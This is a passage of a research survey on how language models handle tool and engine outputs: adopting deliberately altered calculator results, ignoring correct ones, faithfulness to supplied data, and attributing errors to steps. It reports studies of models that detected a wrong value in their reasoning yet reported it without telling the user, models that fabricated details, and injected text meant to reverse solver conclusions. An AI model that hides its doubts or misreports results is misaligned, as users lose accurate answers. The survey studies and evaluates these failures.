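When GPT-4o's tool-based answer conflicted with its own, the tool-based one was right nearly three times as often. For the smallest model in the table, the tool-based answer was almost never the right one. A calculator is equally accurate whichever model uses it, so small models were probably calling the wrong tools, writing bad queries or misreading the outputs.

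Conflicts were most common in mathematics. Cheng and colleagues also tried warning the models about misinformation, rephrasing the questions and retrieving additional documents, but none of these resolved the conflicts effectively. The models are all from 2024 or early 2025, and the questions covered general knowledge as well as calculation, so the percentages are less useful now than the pattern. Always accepting the tool's answer would have helped GPT-4o but made the small models much less accurate.

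Giving a model a correct value when it needs one does not always help either. In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025), researchers had models work out what a program would return. When a model miscalculated, they gave it the correct part of its reasoning and the verified value, then asked it to finish. Some models failed to use the value properly, and others made new mistakes in later steps.

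### Long outputs

A database or web service may return thousands of lines, and the model has to find the ones that matter. Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, tested 15 models on 1,298 questions about real responses from services such as hotel booking and product search. The responses were in JSON, a text format of nested, labelled fields, and typically ran to tens of thousands of characters. GPT-4o had the highest accuracy, at 77%.

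When the responses grew eightfold, accuracy fell by 7% for GPT-4o and by 91% for Mistral-large. Models tended to do better when the relevant record was near the end.

A model can write a short program to extract the answer instead of reading the response. Programs were more accurate for all 15 models on questions that required filtering records or combining them into a total, but 10 of the 15 did better by reading when the question asked for a single value. When GPT-4o switched from reading to programs, it corrected its answers to 40% of the questions about totals and replaced correct answers with wrong ones on 2%. On the single-value questions, it corrected 1% and replaced correct answers with wrong ones on 14%.

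An extraction program is also a query, so it can go wrong in the same ways. One service stored prices as text beginning with "USD", which breaks a program that expects a plain number. A description of the data's structure does not always show such formatting, which may be why models wrote better programs when they could also see the full response.

### Data the model has reason to doubt

An engine may return a result that conflicts with what the model learned in training. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle such input, using short lists of claims about Czech and Slovak subjects. Some lists were true, some were made false by swapping names and dates, and some contained invented names. Nine open models had to turn each list into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak or Upper Sorbian, a minority language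 of eastern Germany.

One false list gave 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain. Meta's Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true date, although its instructions were to use only the supplied data and keep every value unchanged. The correction might be welcome to a historian but not to someone who wanted to know what the database contained.

Such corrections seem to have had little effect on the overall results. On a five-point scale of faithfulness to the data, scored by another model, Kimi K3, the models averaged 4.49 on true lists and 4.44 on matching false ones. When DeepSeek V4 Pro scored them, the difference was more than three times as large, but its scores agreed with those of human raters much less often. Even the smaller difference may come from the scoring, because Kimi gave higher scores than the human raters did, especially for true lists. An explicit instruction to treat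 the data as authoritative changed almost nothing.

The models may not have doubted many of the false lists. Asked to classify the lists as true, false or invented, the best model was right only 54% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. But classifying a list as false did not seem to make the models much less faithful to it. Only the small models were clearly less faithful to the lists they considered false than to those they considered true. Medium-sized models were slightly more faithful to the lists they considered false.

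This problem is much milder than the one Xu and colleagues found, probably in part because a model that is only putting a list into words often has no competing answer of its own, as it would if it had reasoned its way to 18 and the program returned 17.

### Tools that misdescribe their own results

A model can also mislead the user by accurately repeating a tool's incorrect text. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) studied a research assistant that the Pilsudski Institute in New York uses to search an archive of 17,807 documents. The database holds 4,772 documents for 1920, but the search tool fetches at most 20. The text it passed to the model began "Found 20 document(s)" and did not mention the limit. No other information available to the model showed that 4,752 documents were missing.

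Another tool reported searching the "FULL text" of a document, but it had checked at most the first million characters of each field. In one case, the search term first appeared at character 1,000,072, so the tool returned no match.

Jeffries prepared 40 test cases, each with a misleading and a corrected description of the same result. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered from each description five times, for 1,200 answers in all. The table shows how many answers contained an unsupported claim, leaving out eight cases that Jeffries used to refine the grading:

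| Fault in the misleading text | Misleading text | Corrected text |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted that the search covered only part of a document | 100% | 8% |
| Omitted that more documents matched than it listed | 62% | 0% |
| Presented an estimated page number as exact | 100% | 20% |
| Omitted which numbering system an identifier belonged to | 100% | 94% |

The corrected texts sometimes also told the model how to present the result, so the extra facts may not account for the whole improvement.

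A second model that checks the answer against the tool's text is misled in the same way. Jeffries gave three checking models false answers of the first three kinds. With the misleading text they accepted the answers all 90 times, and with the corrected text they rejected them all 90 times. The misleading text did support the false answers, so accepting them was not a checking error.

Better wording barely helped with identifiers. The archive numbers its documents and its scanned pages separately, and almost every document number also belongs to an unrelated scan. The questions asked for a scan number, but the tool returned only a document number. Most answers gave the document number anyway, and only 7 of 120 stated that the output had no scan number. Anyone who entered that number would usually see the wrong page, with no error message.

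### Letting a program take the last step

If a model does not reliably carry a result through to its answer, a program may be able to do it instead. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tested this on tasks where a fixed rule determines the final answer from an intermediate structure. In one task, the model grades a chemistry student's answer by marking each item on a checklist true or false, then adds up the points for the true items. If the items are worth 3, 2 and 1 points and the model marks the first two true, the score should be 5. If the researchers then change the second item to false and ask for the score again, it should be 3.

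They ran such tests on 12 open models. The other tasks were checking claims by answering sub-questions, checking statements against a table, and predicting a program's output by tracing its steps. They measured how often each model's answer followed from its own structure, and how often it also followed from the edited one. On three of the four tasks, the rate for the edited structure was about 18 to 23 percentage points lower on average, so the models' answers often agreed with their checklists without depending on them.

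On the program-tracing task, the largest Qwen model had a gap of 58 points. Somov and colleagues think the stronger models could compute the output directly from the program and so ignored the edited trace. This fits the evidence from Claude Opus 4.6, where an answer the model had already worked out overrode the tool's. Models were also more likely to follow an edit that introduced an error than one that corrected it, so correcting a model's working may not be a reliable way to correct its answer.

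The researchers then moved the last step into a tool. The model copied the checklist into a tool call, a program applied the rule, and the program's result counted as the answer. In most combinations of model and task, the gap shrank to less than 3 points. The main exceptions were small models that had trouble copying the structure. Gemma 2 2B, for instance, still had a gap of 26 points on the chemistry task.

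Instructions to prioritize the edited structure were much less dependable. With the strongest wording, Qwen 3 8B followed both structures more often on the chemistry task (63% of cases, up from 52%) but less often on the fact-checking task (21%, down from 31%). Training the model to prefer answers that followed the edits raised the chemistry figure to 73% but left the fact-checking figure at 29%.

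This is good evidence for having a program apply a rule when it can. It is weak evidence on whether models report tool outputs faithfully, because the program's result was the final answer in this experiment and the models didn't have to report it.

### Checking the conclusion against the verdict

The same approach works for some answers from logic solvers, whose certificates do not cover the model's report. Suppose a solver searches for an input that would make a payment program charge a customer twice, and proves that no such input exists. The program is safe in this respect, but a model could reverse the conclusion in two ways:

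- "The solver found no such input, so the program can charge a customer twice."
- "The solver found such an input, so the program can charge a customer twice."

A check that only compares the answer's stated verdict with the real one will accept the first sentence, because it states the verdict correctly, and a check that only tests whether the answer is self-consistent will accept the second. Huang and Deng prove that a check can catch every reversal without false alarms only if it compares the stated conclusion with the one that the real verdict implies.

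The proof is short and follows almost directly from the definition of a reversal, but it rules out simpler checks that might seem sufficient, such as searching the answer for the word "unsatisfiable". It also implies that any software making the comparison must be able to work out the right conclusion from the verdict. The software can therefore print that conclusion itself, and the model no longer has to report it.

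Printing also avoids having to extract a conclusion from ordinary prose, which may require another language model. Huang and Deng had their models answer in a fixed two-line format, but most users would find such answers unhelpful.

In the experiments, five open models reported verdicts on small logical formulas. When there was no attempt to mislead the models, Llama 3.1 8B reversed 4 of 240 verdicts and the other four reversed none. Llama's 1.7% error rate is close to the 2% assumed for reporting errors in the earlier illustration of the accuracy ceiling. When the input included untrusted text meant to change the conclusion, all five models made many more errors. A warning in the prompt reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

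The low error rate without interference makes sense because the models only had to report a yes-or-no verdict on a formula they had not been solving themselves. DeepSeek-R1 was a partial exception because, in a related test, it tried to solve the formula itself instead of reporting the verdict and usually ran out of time.

### What direct printing can and cannot do

Printing the engine's result is not new. *PAL* returned whatever its program computed, and a database system can display a total without passing it through a model. The displayed result then always matches the engine's output, so a user can trace it to a particular query.

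But if the model cannot change the engine's output, it also cannot reject a bad result. In the earlier illustration, perfect reporting would raise the success rate from 0.881 to 0.899, below the 0.917 reached by a model that corrects 30% of the failures. Printing the output could therefore make answers easier to trace but slightly less accurate.

A system could keep most of both benefits by letting the model query the engine again before the answer is final. For √(x + 6) = x, a model that detects that −2 is not a solution can send the original equation to the engine instead of deleting −2 in its written answer. The software then prints the result of the second query, so the user sees a correct answer that matches a recorded computation.

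Printing also passes on any fault in the output. "Found 20 document(s)" is just as misleading on a screen as in a model's summary. An exact result may still be unusable. GPT-4, for example, received a probability as a fraction with a 1,521-digit numerator. Software can convert such a fraction to a decimal, but only if someone has anticipated the need.

Many questions have no answer that software can compute from a solver's verdict. If a solver proves that no staff timetable satisfies all of a hospital's rules, the software can print "No timetable exists." A manager who then asks which rule to relax needs advice that depends on the hospital's priorities. Huang and Deng's check cannot test that advice, because the verdict does not determine a correct answer to compare it with.

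Explanations have the same difficulty. Suppose a database query shows that a shop's revenue fell by 12% in March. The software can print that figure and flag the model's text if it gives a different one. But if the model adds that revenue fell because a competitor opened nearby, the query result neither supports nor contradicts the explanation. Readers may still trust the explanation more because it appears below an exact figure.

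## Passing on a wrong output without checking it

A model that checks a correct engine output gives the same answer as one that copies it. Mature engines rarely make errors, so ordinary accuracy tests show little about how a model handles a wrong output. Researchers therefore deliberately alter outputs before the model receives them. Because they know the correct and altered values, they can tell whether a wrong answer came from the tool or from the model's own mistake.

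*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024), an early experiment of this kind, gave five models 300 short calculations such as 9 × (20 + 7) and the output of a broken calculator. The calculator had replaced a digit, shifted the magnitude or flipped the sign. The models often copied the wrong number and generated a false justification for it. Adding a warning that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when it reasoned step by step. GPT-4, which had avoided most of the errors even without the warning, rose from 86% to 89%.

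### Adoption and override rates

The adoption rate is the share of cases in which a wrong engine output ends up in the final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model answers correctly without the engine.

Suppose a model receives an altered output for each of ten problems and reports the altered value in four of them, so its adoption rate is 40%. Without the tool, it solves eight of the ten problems. It adopted the altered value in two of those eight, so its override rate is 2 out of 8, or 25%. The other two adoptions are easier to excuse, because the model had no correct answer of its own to compare with the output.

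### An interpreter that returns altered numbers

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) measured both rates for 14 models in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. One of the tools was a Python interpreter, which the models used on 300 arithmetic problems, with 50 each on addition, multiplication, division, remainders, logarithms and powers. A typical problem is to find the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, rounded to three decimal places.

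The interpreter ran each program correctly, but the researchers then multiplied or divided every number in its output by a fixed factor, and flipped the sign in half the problems. For the smaller errors, the factor was between 1.01 and 2. The correct logarithm is 7.047, so with a factor of 1.2 the model would receive 8.456 or 5.872, possibly with a minus sign. A model counted as correct without the tool if it solved the problem in at least two of three attempts.

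The table shows the results for the smaller errors, for seven of the models and for the average of all 14:

| Model | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 93.0% | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.0% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.4% | 20.4% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | 68.8% | 37.9% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93.1% | 48.8% | 49.1% |
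| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.3% | 58.0% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 93.6% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| Average of 14 models | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

A model's accuracy at arithmetic does not predict how often it will accept a wrong output. GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.7 Flash were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4-nano abandoned its correct answers more than eight times as often.

The models seem to apply a rough test of plausibility. They adopted 56.3% of the altered values that kept the right sign and 14.7% of those with the wrong sign. They also adopted 13.0% of wrong sums, compared with 57.1% of wrong logarithms. But they adopted 24.5% of the altered values when the factor was above 2 and could be as large as 101.

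Accepting a slightly wrong product of two long decimals is quite reasonable, because a Python interpreter almost never gets a one-line calculation wrong, while these models get about 15% of such calculations wrong when they work alone. The prompt also told them to use the tool. Accepting the wrong logarithm is harder to excuse, because 2.5⁷ is about 610 and 2.5⁸ is about 1,526, so the answer must lie between 7 and 8. These reasons also don't excuse GPT-5.4-nano for adopting values with the wrong sign 43.8% of the time.

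Yang and colleagues also tested seven models on 871 problems from GSM-Hard, the set of grade-school word problems with large numbers that came out of the *PAL* experiments. The override rate averaged 21.4% across the models and ranged from 0.3% to 35.7%. The weakness therefore appears in word problems as well as bare sums, though some models hardly show it. The researchers did not test the largest current models with the interpreter.

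### The same number from a user

For six of the models, Yang and colleagues also put the altered number directly into the user's message. The average adoption rate fell from 40.2% to 1.8%, and the override rate fell from 39.4% to 0.2%. The models evidently worked out the answer themselves and ignored the number they were given.

This comparison changes more than the source of the number. In one condition the model has a tool and an instruction to use it, and in the other it has only a claim in a message. Still, an experimenter who tested how a model handles faulty tools by writing the wrong values into the prompt would conclude that there was almost no problem.

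When the user's number was correct, ignoring it also lowered the models' accuracy slightly, by about 3 percentage points compared with when they received the number from the tool.

### Doubts that do not reach the user

Some models work out the right value and then report the wrong one. Yang and colleagues used another model to examine the full reasoning of two Qwen models in cases where they had adopted an altered number. The smaller model mentioned a conflict or problem with the output in 87.9% of these cases and stated the correct value in 73.0%. For the larger model, the figures were 96.0% and 64.2%. Only 12 of their 528 final answers included a warning to the user that anything might be wrong.

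The corresponding figures for GPT models are much lower, but OpenAI provides only summaries of their reasoning, so their full reasoning may include doubts that the summaries omit.

The design of the experiment may explain some of this behaviour. The factor that altered the outputs stayed the same throughout each problem, so a model that ran its program again got the same wrong number and could take it as confirmation. Running a calculation with a known answer would have been a better check, because with a factor of 1.2 the interpreter would print 4.8 for 2 + 2.

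In one test, the prompt instructed the models to perform one different check, rather than repeat the code, if the result conflicted with what they knew or could derive. This lowered the six models' average adoption rate from 40.2% to 30.4%. Their accuracy with correct outputs stayed at almost 100%, so the instruction did not make them reject good results. The benefit varied by model. GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate fell from 60.4% to 31.3%, while Gemma 4 31B's did not change. An instruction to tell the user about conflicts lowered the average only to 38.6%.

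### Mandatory and optional checking

A system can also require a check instead of recommending one. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) compared these approaches on 31 problems in arithmetic, algebra, calculus and number theory. It used two Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and altered at most one tool output per problem.

Under the mandatory policy, the system intercepted the model's first answer, told it to check its reasoning and tool use, and had it submit an answer again. Under the two optional policies, the model could call a checker but didn't have to. One checker was a fresh copy of the model that saw only the problem and the disputed result. The other tested the result with a different mathematical operation, such as substituting a root into its equation.

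With correct outputs and no checking policy, both models solved every problem that the researchers could grade. The table shows their accuracy when an output had been altered:

| Policy | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 72.4% | 81.5% |
| Mandatory review | 100% | 100% |
| Optional fresh reviewer | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Optional check by another method | 79.3% | 84.6% |

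In one problem, Haiku had to integrate 4x² from 1 to 3. The correct value is 104/3, but the tool returned 156/5. With no check, Haiku reported 156/5. Under the mandatory policy, it first submitted the same wrong answer, then worked through the integral by hand, found the mismatch and corrected its answer.

The review also helped with an incomplete output. For x² − 11x + 24 = 0, the tool returned only the root 8. Haiku wrote that a quadratic usually has two solutions, factored the expression and added the root 3.

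Both checkers were optional, and the models called the fresh reviewer in only 7 of 54 trials and the other checker in 19 of 55. When they called one, they gave the right answer in 25 of 26 trials. This probably overstates how good the checkers are, because a model may call one mainly when it has already detected a problem.

In one trial, Sonnet had to find the remainder when 84 × 86 + 16 is divided by 19. It correctly wrote that the sum is 7,240, but accepted the tool's remainder of 0 when the correct remainder is 1. It then submitted 0 without calling the reviewer.

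Models sometimes checked a result without calling the official checker, for example by redoing the calculation by hand. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi counted every kind of check and found at least one in 91% of the trials with mandatory review, and in 69% and 75% of the trials with the two optional checkers. When the checker was optional, the models were right in 76 of the 78 trials where they did some kind of check and in 12 of the 31 where they did none.

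These results are a good reason to require a check, but weaker evidence of how well it would work elsewhere. The problems were easy enough to solve without a tool, and Sonnet's improvement comes from only five problems, too few to rule out chance. The researchers also altered only one output, so a retry returned the correct value. In 11 of the 55 trials with mandatory review, the model simply repeated the same call and got the right value. The interpreter in Yang and colleagues' experiment would have returned the wrong value again.

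### Temporary and persistent faults

A tool that keeps returning wrong results can leave a model less accurate than it would be with no help. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, a calculator for 100 grade-school problems. The model solved 83% of them when the calculator worked and 52% when it returned no results. It solved only 14% when every result was off by about 10% and repeating a calculation returned the same wrong value. This was a small pilot, but unlike many such tests, it includes a baseline, since the 52% figure shows how the model would have done without help.

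*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, started with cases in which a model had correctly answered a question by looking up documents. It replaced one important search result with a wrong, missing or irrelevant one, then let the model continue with unaltered results. The models still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the 3,175 altered runs.

In 54.8% of the runs, however, the model reached the right answer without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. This is enough for a user who needs only that one answer, but the user does not learn that the tool is faulty, and anyone who later inspects the record will find an unexplained contradiction between the tool's result and the answer. The study concerns retrieval, where a second document can often supply the missing fact, so its recovery rate may not apply to calculations.

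### Why models copy some outputs and ignore others

These experiments seem to conflict with the finding that models often reject correct outputs in favour of their own reasoning. The studies differ in several ways that could account for this:

| | Correct outputs ignored (Xu and colleagues) | Wrong outputs adopted (Yang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters | 14 open and closed models, many of them larger |
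| Training | Reinforcement learning to combine reasoning with Python | General-purpose training |
| Problems | Mostly competition mathematics | Mostly single calculations |
| Source of the error | The model's own reasoning | Changes made after the program ran |
| Instructions | For two models, freedom to disbelieve the output | Use the tool to solve the problem |

Model size probably explains little about how often a model adopts a wrong value. In the interpreter test, the larger ordinary Qwen3 model adopted fewer wrong values than the smaller one (37.9% versus 52.2%), but GPT-OSS-120B adopted slightly more than GPT-OSS-20B.

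*When the Tool Decides* (Wang and Vemuri, 2026) even found that larger models deferred more. The models sorted research papers by subject with help from a neural network that was often wrong. A model with 1.5 billion parameters agreed with the network about 60% of the time, and one with 7 billion agreed 98% of the time. The smallest model's disagreements mostly made its answers worse, so it was no better at spotting the network's errors. The network was not a symbolic engine, and all of these models were small, but the result is a reason not to expect the problem to disappear as models grow.

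Training is a more plausible explanation. The models that Xu and colleagues studied had learned by trial and error with a working interpreter. When the interpreter works, a wrong output almost always comes from a mistake in the model's program, so a model could learn to doubt its programs too much. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

The difficulty of the problem also matters. In a competition problem, a program often settles only part of the question, and the model may have reached its own conclusion through pages of reasoning, whereas for a single logarithm the program's output is the whole answer. Yang and colleagues' results fit this account. On these simple calculations, the six models adopted 40.2% of the wrong values, but when the interpreter worked properly they almost never ignored its output and were right 99.8% of the time.

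If having a separate answer helps a model resist a wrong output, models that reason at length should adopt fewer wrong values. The reasoning versions of the two Qwen models did, with adoption rates 13 and 19 points lower than the ordinary versions for the smaller errors. But *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), which tested six models with several kinds of tool fault, found that reasoning versions noticed fewer failures than their ordinary counterparts.

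Finally, it matters where the error came from. If a model writes a program that answers the wrong question, it can find the mistake by rereading the program. But when researchers alter the output of a correct program, rereading the program only gives the model more reason to believe the result. A model could therefore be good at catching errors in its own programs and poor at catching an engine's errors, or the reverse. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to give the same models the same problems with both kinds of error.

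### The cost of a blanket rule

A model that always accepts the engine's output is as accurate as the engine, so accepting is better than ignoring whenever the engine is right more often than the model alone. Qwen3 30B solved 65.6% of the arithmetic problems alone and 100% with a working interpreter, so always accepting the output would be the better rule for it unless the interpreter was wrong more than about a third of the time. A model that ignores the tool looks ideal in a test where every output is wrong, so a low rate of adopting wrong outputs means little without the model's accuracy when the outputs are correct.

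Yang and colleagues showed this trade-off by directly changing a model's internal signals. They measured how these signals differed between altered and correct outputs, then shifted them in that direction while Qwen3 30B was working. A small shift lowered the rate at which the model adopted altered outputs from 58% to 45% without reducing its accuracy on correct ones. The largest shift lowered adoption to 3%, but it also reduced accuracy on correct outputs from 100% to 10%.

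Warnings can have a similar effect. When Sun and colleagues asked models only to accept or reject a calculator's output, warning the smaller models led them to reject many correct results as well.

A model's false-distrust rate is how often it wrongly flags correct outputs. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi measured a rate of 3.2% for each of their two models when review was mandatory. That is one case in 31, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%. These false flags did not lower the final accuracy in their test, where the models could easily redo the calculations.

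Even a 3.2% false-alarm rate can be high when errors are rare. Suppose an engine returns 1,000 outputs and one is wrong. A review that catches the wrong one and flags 3.2% of the others will flag 33 outputs, 32 of them correct. If the model replaces each flagged output with its own answer, it could lose up to 32 correct answers to repair one. If 100 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong, the same review will flag about 129, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewing is therefore much more useful when it can also catch bad queries, which are far more common than engine bugs.

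False alarms may also be more frequent than 3.2% in other settings. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, models reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. When the tool did fail, they reported a problem in 91.3% of trials if it returned an error message and in 58.8% if it returned a plausible wrong value. Telling them to check after every call did not close this gap.

How a model responds to a suspicious output matters as much as noticing it. Zhang and colleagues tried a filter that withheld inconsistent search results. With 70% of the results corrupted, the filter raised Qwen2.5-7B's score but lowered that of Llama 3.1 8B, which had much less knowledge of its own to fall back on. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) similarly found that a warning about a suspicious output improved results when it listed other tools the model could use to recover, but had no measurable benefit without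 that list.

When an output looks doubtful, the model should therefore run a different calculation before changing its answer. In the logarithm problem, rerunning the program would return 8.456 again. If that result were correct, raising 2.5 to the power 8.456 would give 637.1, but it gives about 2,317. The faulty interpreter would inflate this to about 2,780, so the check would expose the error even when run on the same interpreter.

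## Finding which step caused a wrong answer

An accuracy score counts wrong answers but doesn't show which step produced them. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples in which an AI agent wrongly answered 0 to a question about a hospital patient. In the first, the agent had to count the patient's ostomy outputs since a certain date. It searched the procedure records and found none, but the hospital stores these measurements as observations, and the correct answer was 68. In the second, the agent had to count the patient's prescriptions for famotidine. It retrieved the right records, but its program looked for the drug's name in the wrong field. The correct answer was 1.

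The wrong ostomy and famotidine counts lower the accuracy score equally, but a better search would have fixed only the ostomy count, and a better program would have fixed only the famotidine count.

### The substitution test

To find out how much a step contributes to the errors, researchers can replace it with a version known to be good and rerun the same questions. For example, an expert can write the queries, or software can print the engine's output directly instead of having the model report it.

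Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions under three conditions:

| Who writes the query | Who reports the result | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Model | 850 |
| Expert | Model | 930 |
| Expert | Software prints it | 980 |

The original system makes 150 errors. Expert queries remove 80 of them, and printing the result removes another 50. The other 20 remain after both changes, so they must have another cause, such as a bug in the engine, missing data or a mistake in the answer key.

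The split of 80 errors from queries and 50 from reporting depends on the order of the substitutions. Suppose the researchers first print the results of the model's own queries, and 870 answers are right. Printing now removes only 20 errors, and expert queries then remove 110. The split changes because on 30 questions the model wrote a bad query and would also have misreported a good result. Neither change fixes these questions alone, so all 30 are counted under whichever change comes second.

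Running all four combinations on the same questions shows the overlap. If no change breaks an answer that was right, 80 errors come from the query alone, 20 from the report alone, 30 from both and 20 from neither. Averaging over the two orders in which the steps can be fixed gives a single number for each step, 95 for queries and 35 for reporting. This average is called the Shapley value. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), which studies losses made by financial agents, uses it to divide the blame evenly when either of two faults would have been enough to cause the failure. But the average doesn't show that 30 of the errors will remain until someone fixes both steps.

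Replacing one step at a time can also count an error twice. In the earlier example of √(x + 6) = x, the answer was wrong only if the model sent the squared equation and then failed to test −2. Correcting either step would have given the right answer, so testing them separately would attribute the whole error to each. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) simulated a process that failed only when both of two steps went wrong. Testing the steps one at a time overstated their total effect, while Shapley values divided it almost equally, at 0.44 and 0.45.

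If a substitution changes nothing, the original step may still be faulty. A model that ignores engine outputs would score 850 with expert queries too, however bad its own queries were. Alzahrani (2026), in *Verify Claims, Not Scores*, found a similar case in a simulated investment system that contains no language model. Telling the system the true state of the market brought no clear improvement. The later forecasting component reproduced only 29% of the real difference in average returns between rising markets and crises, so it would have hidden most of the benefit. Bypassing that component improved the results. Alzahrani therefore records a substitution with no effect as "unresolved" whenever a later step could have hidden an improvement.

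A substitution can even lower the score, since direct printing removes any corrections the model was making to bad outputs.

### A substitution test on retail data

In *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind on 1,680 questions about a simulated retail business. Some of the data is in database tables and some in text, such as product reviews. The hardest questions require three steps. One asks for the most common delivery date of a product. To identify the product, the system must first find the seller with whom a customer spent the most, then the most expensive product the customer bought from that seller.

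The researchers gave their system one kind of correct information at a time. The table shows its accuracy on the three-step questions:

| Correct information supplied | Questions about tables | Questions about text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1% | 22.1% |
| Which data source to use at each step | 39.3% | 26.7% |
| The plan | 59.4% | 25.0% |
| The answers to the intermediate steps | 50.2% | 43.3% |
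| The evidence for every step | 98.3% | 97.1% |

When given the right evidence, the system almost always answered correctly, so most of its errors came from earlier steps. Giving it a correct plan helped most with tables, and giving it correct intermediate answers helped most with text. The gains can't be added together because each row is compared with the original system and the kinds of information overlap.

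Supplying correct information sometimes reduced accuracy. On two-step questions about tables, supplying the intermediate answers lowered it from 56.1% to 46.9%, so a correct replacement can evidently still work badly with the rest of the system.

A language model's answers also vary from run to run, so a substitution test needs control runs with no substitution. Over five such runs, the overall accuracy of Choi and colleagues' system stayed between 42.1% and 42.9%. Most of the differences in the table are much larger than this 0.8-point range, although accuracy within each row will vary more because a row covers only some of the questions.

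### Skipping a tool and ignoring its result

Writing expert queries is expensive. A cheaper approach is to design tasks so that the record of a single run shows where the model failed. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) does this with 1,000 tasks in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate.

In 750 of the tasks, the model needs a tool, and the tool returns an invented value that contradicts what the model probably remembers. For example, it may return a share price of $247.83 when the training data suggests about $180. If the model answers $247.83, it almost certainly used the result. In the other 250 tasks, which are controls, the model has the same tools but needs only general knowledge to answer.

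Soni uses four failure labels:

- **Tool-Skip:** the model never makes a valid call to the tool it needs.
- **Result-Ignore:** it calls the tool but doesn't use the result.
- **Output-Fabrication:** it calls the tool but adds invented details, such as dates or statistics, that the tool did not return.
- **Unnecessary-Tool-Use:** it calls a tool on a control task.

Of 19 models, the best was Grok 4.3, which called the right tool and used its result faithfully on 86.33% of the tasks that required one. The table compares it with five others on the same 750 tasks:

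| Model | Clean use | Skipped the tool | Ignored the result | Fabricated details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 77.4% | 21.6% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% |

Eighteen of the 19 models skipped the tool more often than they ignored its result, usually by a wide margin. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which ignored the result in about 38% of the cases where it had called the tool. The models other than the two Llama models skipped the tool on 12% to 29% of the tasks and ignored its result on less than 6%.

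The Llama models also called tools when they didn't need them. Llama 3.1 70B did so on 78% of the control tasks, while the similarly sized Qwen2.5 72B never did.

The low rates of ignored results probably don't apply to every setting. The finance prompt told models that the tool's value was "ground truth" and that they must never replace it with a remembered one. A model also can't work out a share price for itself, so it has no competing calculation like those that led models to reject correct programs in Xu and colleagues' mathematics problems. And *ToolFailBench* rewards a model for reporting whatever the tool returns, but the adoption rate counts this as a failure when the output is wrong.

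The scores also depend on how the answers are labeled. Soni took the majority label from two language-model judges and a simple program that checks whether the expected value appears in the answer. The average rate of clean use was 71.05% with the program alone and 75.02% with the majority label. For Grok 4.3, the figures were 80.67% and 86.33%. Exact matching can reject a faithful answer that writes the value differently, such as "5h 47m" for 347 minutes. The judges were instructed to accept such answers, and together they overruled the program in 8.4% of cases.

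A better program might have closed much of this gap. Choi and colleagues' program converted numbers, dates and names to a standard form before comparing them. It marked 46.8% of 10,890 answers as correct, compared with 47.3% for a model judge.

Soni's two judges also disagreed, with one giving a rate of clean use that averaged about six percentage points lower than the other's. Soni reports no human audit of the labels, so it is hard to say which judge was more accurate. The large difference between skipped tools and ignored results is much more reliable than any exact percentage.

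### Scoring retrieval and answers separately

*FHIR-AgentBench* has 2,931 questions from clinicians about real patients, whose records have had identifying details removed. The records follow FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data. Each question comes with a list of the records needed to answer it, so the benchmark can score retrieval separately from the answer. The retrieval scores are recall, the share of needed records that the agent retrieved, and precision, the share of retrieved records that were needed.

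The table shows the results for four agents built on o4-mini:

| Agent | Precision | Recall | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round, no code | 41% | 58% | 22% |
| One round, with code | 41% | 58% | 33% |
| Several rounds, no code | 33% | 71% | 20% |
| Several rounds, with code | 35% | 68% | 50% |

Allowing several rounds of retrieval raised recall, but improved the answers only when the agent could also write programs to process the records. A test on agents without code would have shown no benefit from better retrieval, because the later processing step masked it.

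The contrast was sharpest on questions whose answer was in the patient's basic record. The one-round agents always retrieved the needed record, but they answered correctly 57% of the time with code and never without it.

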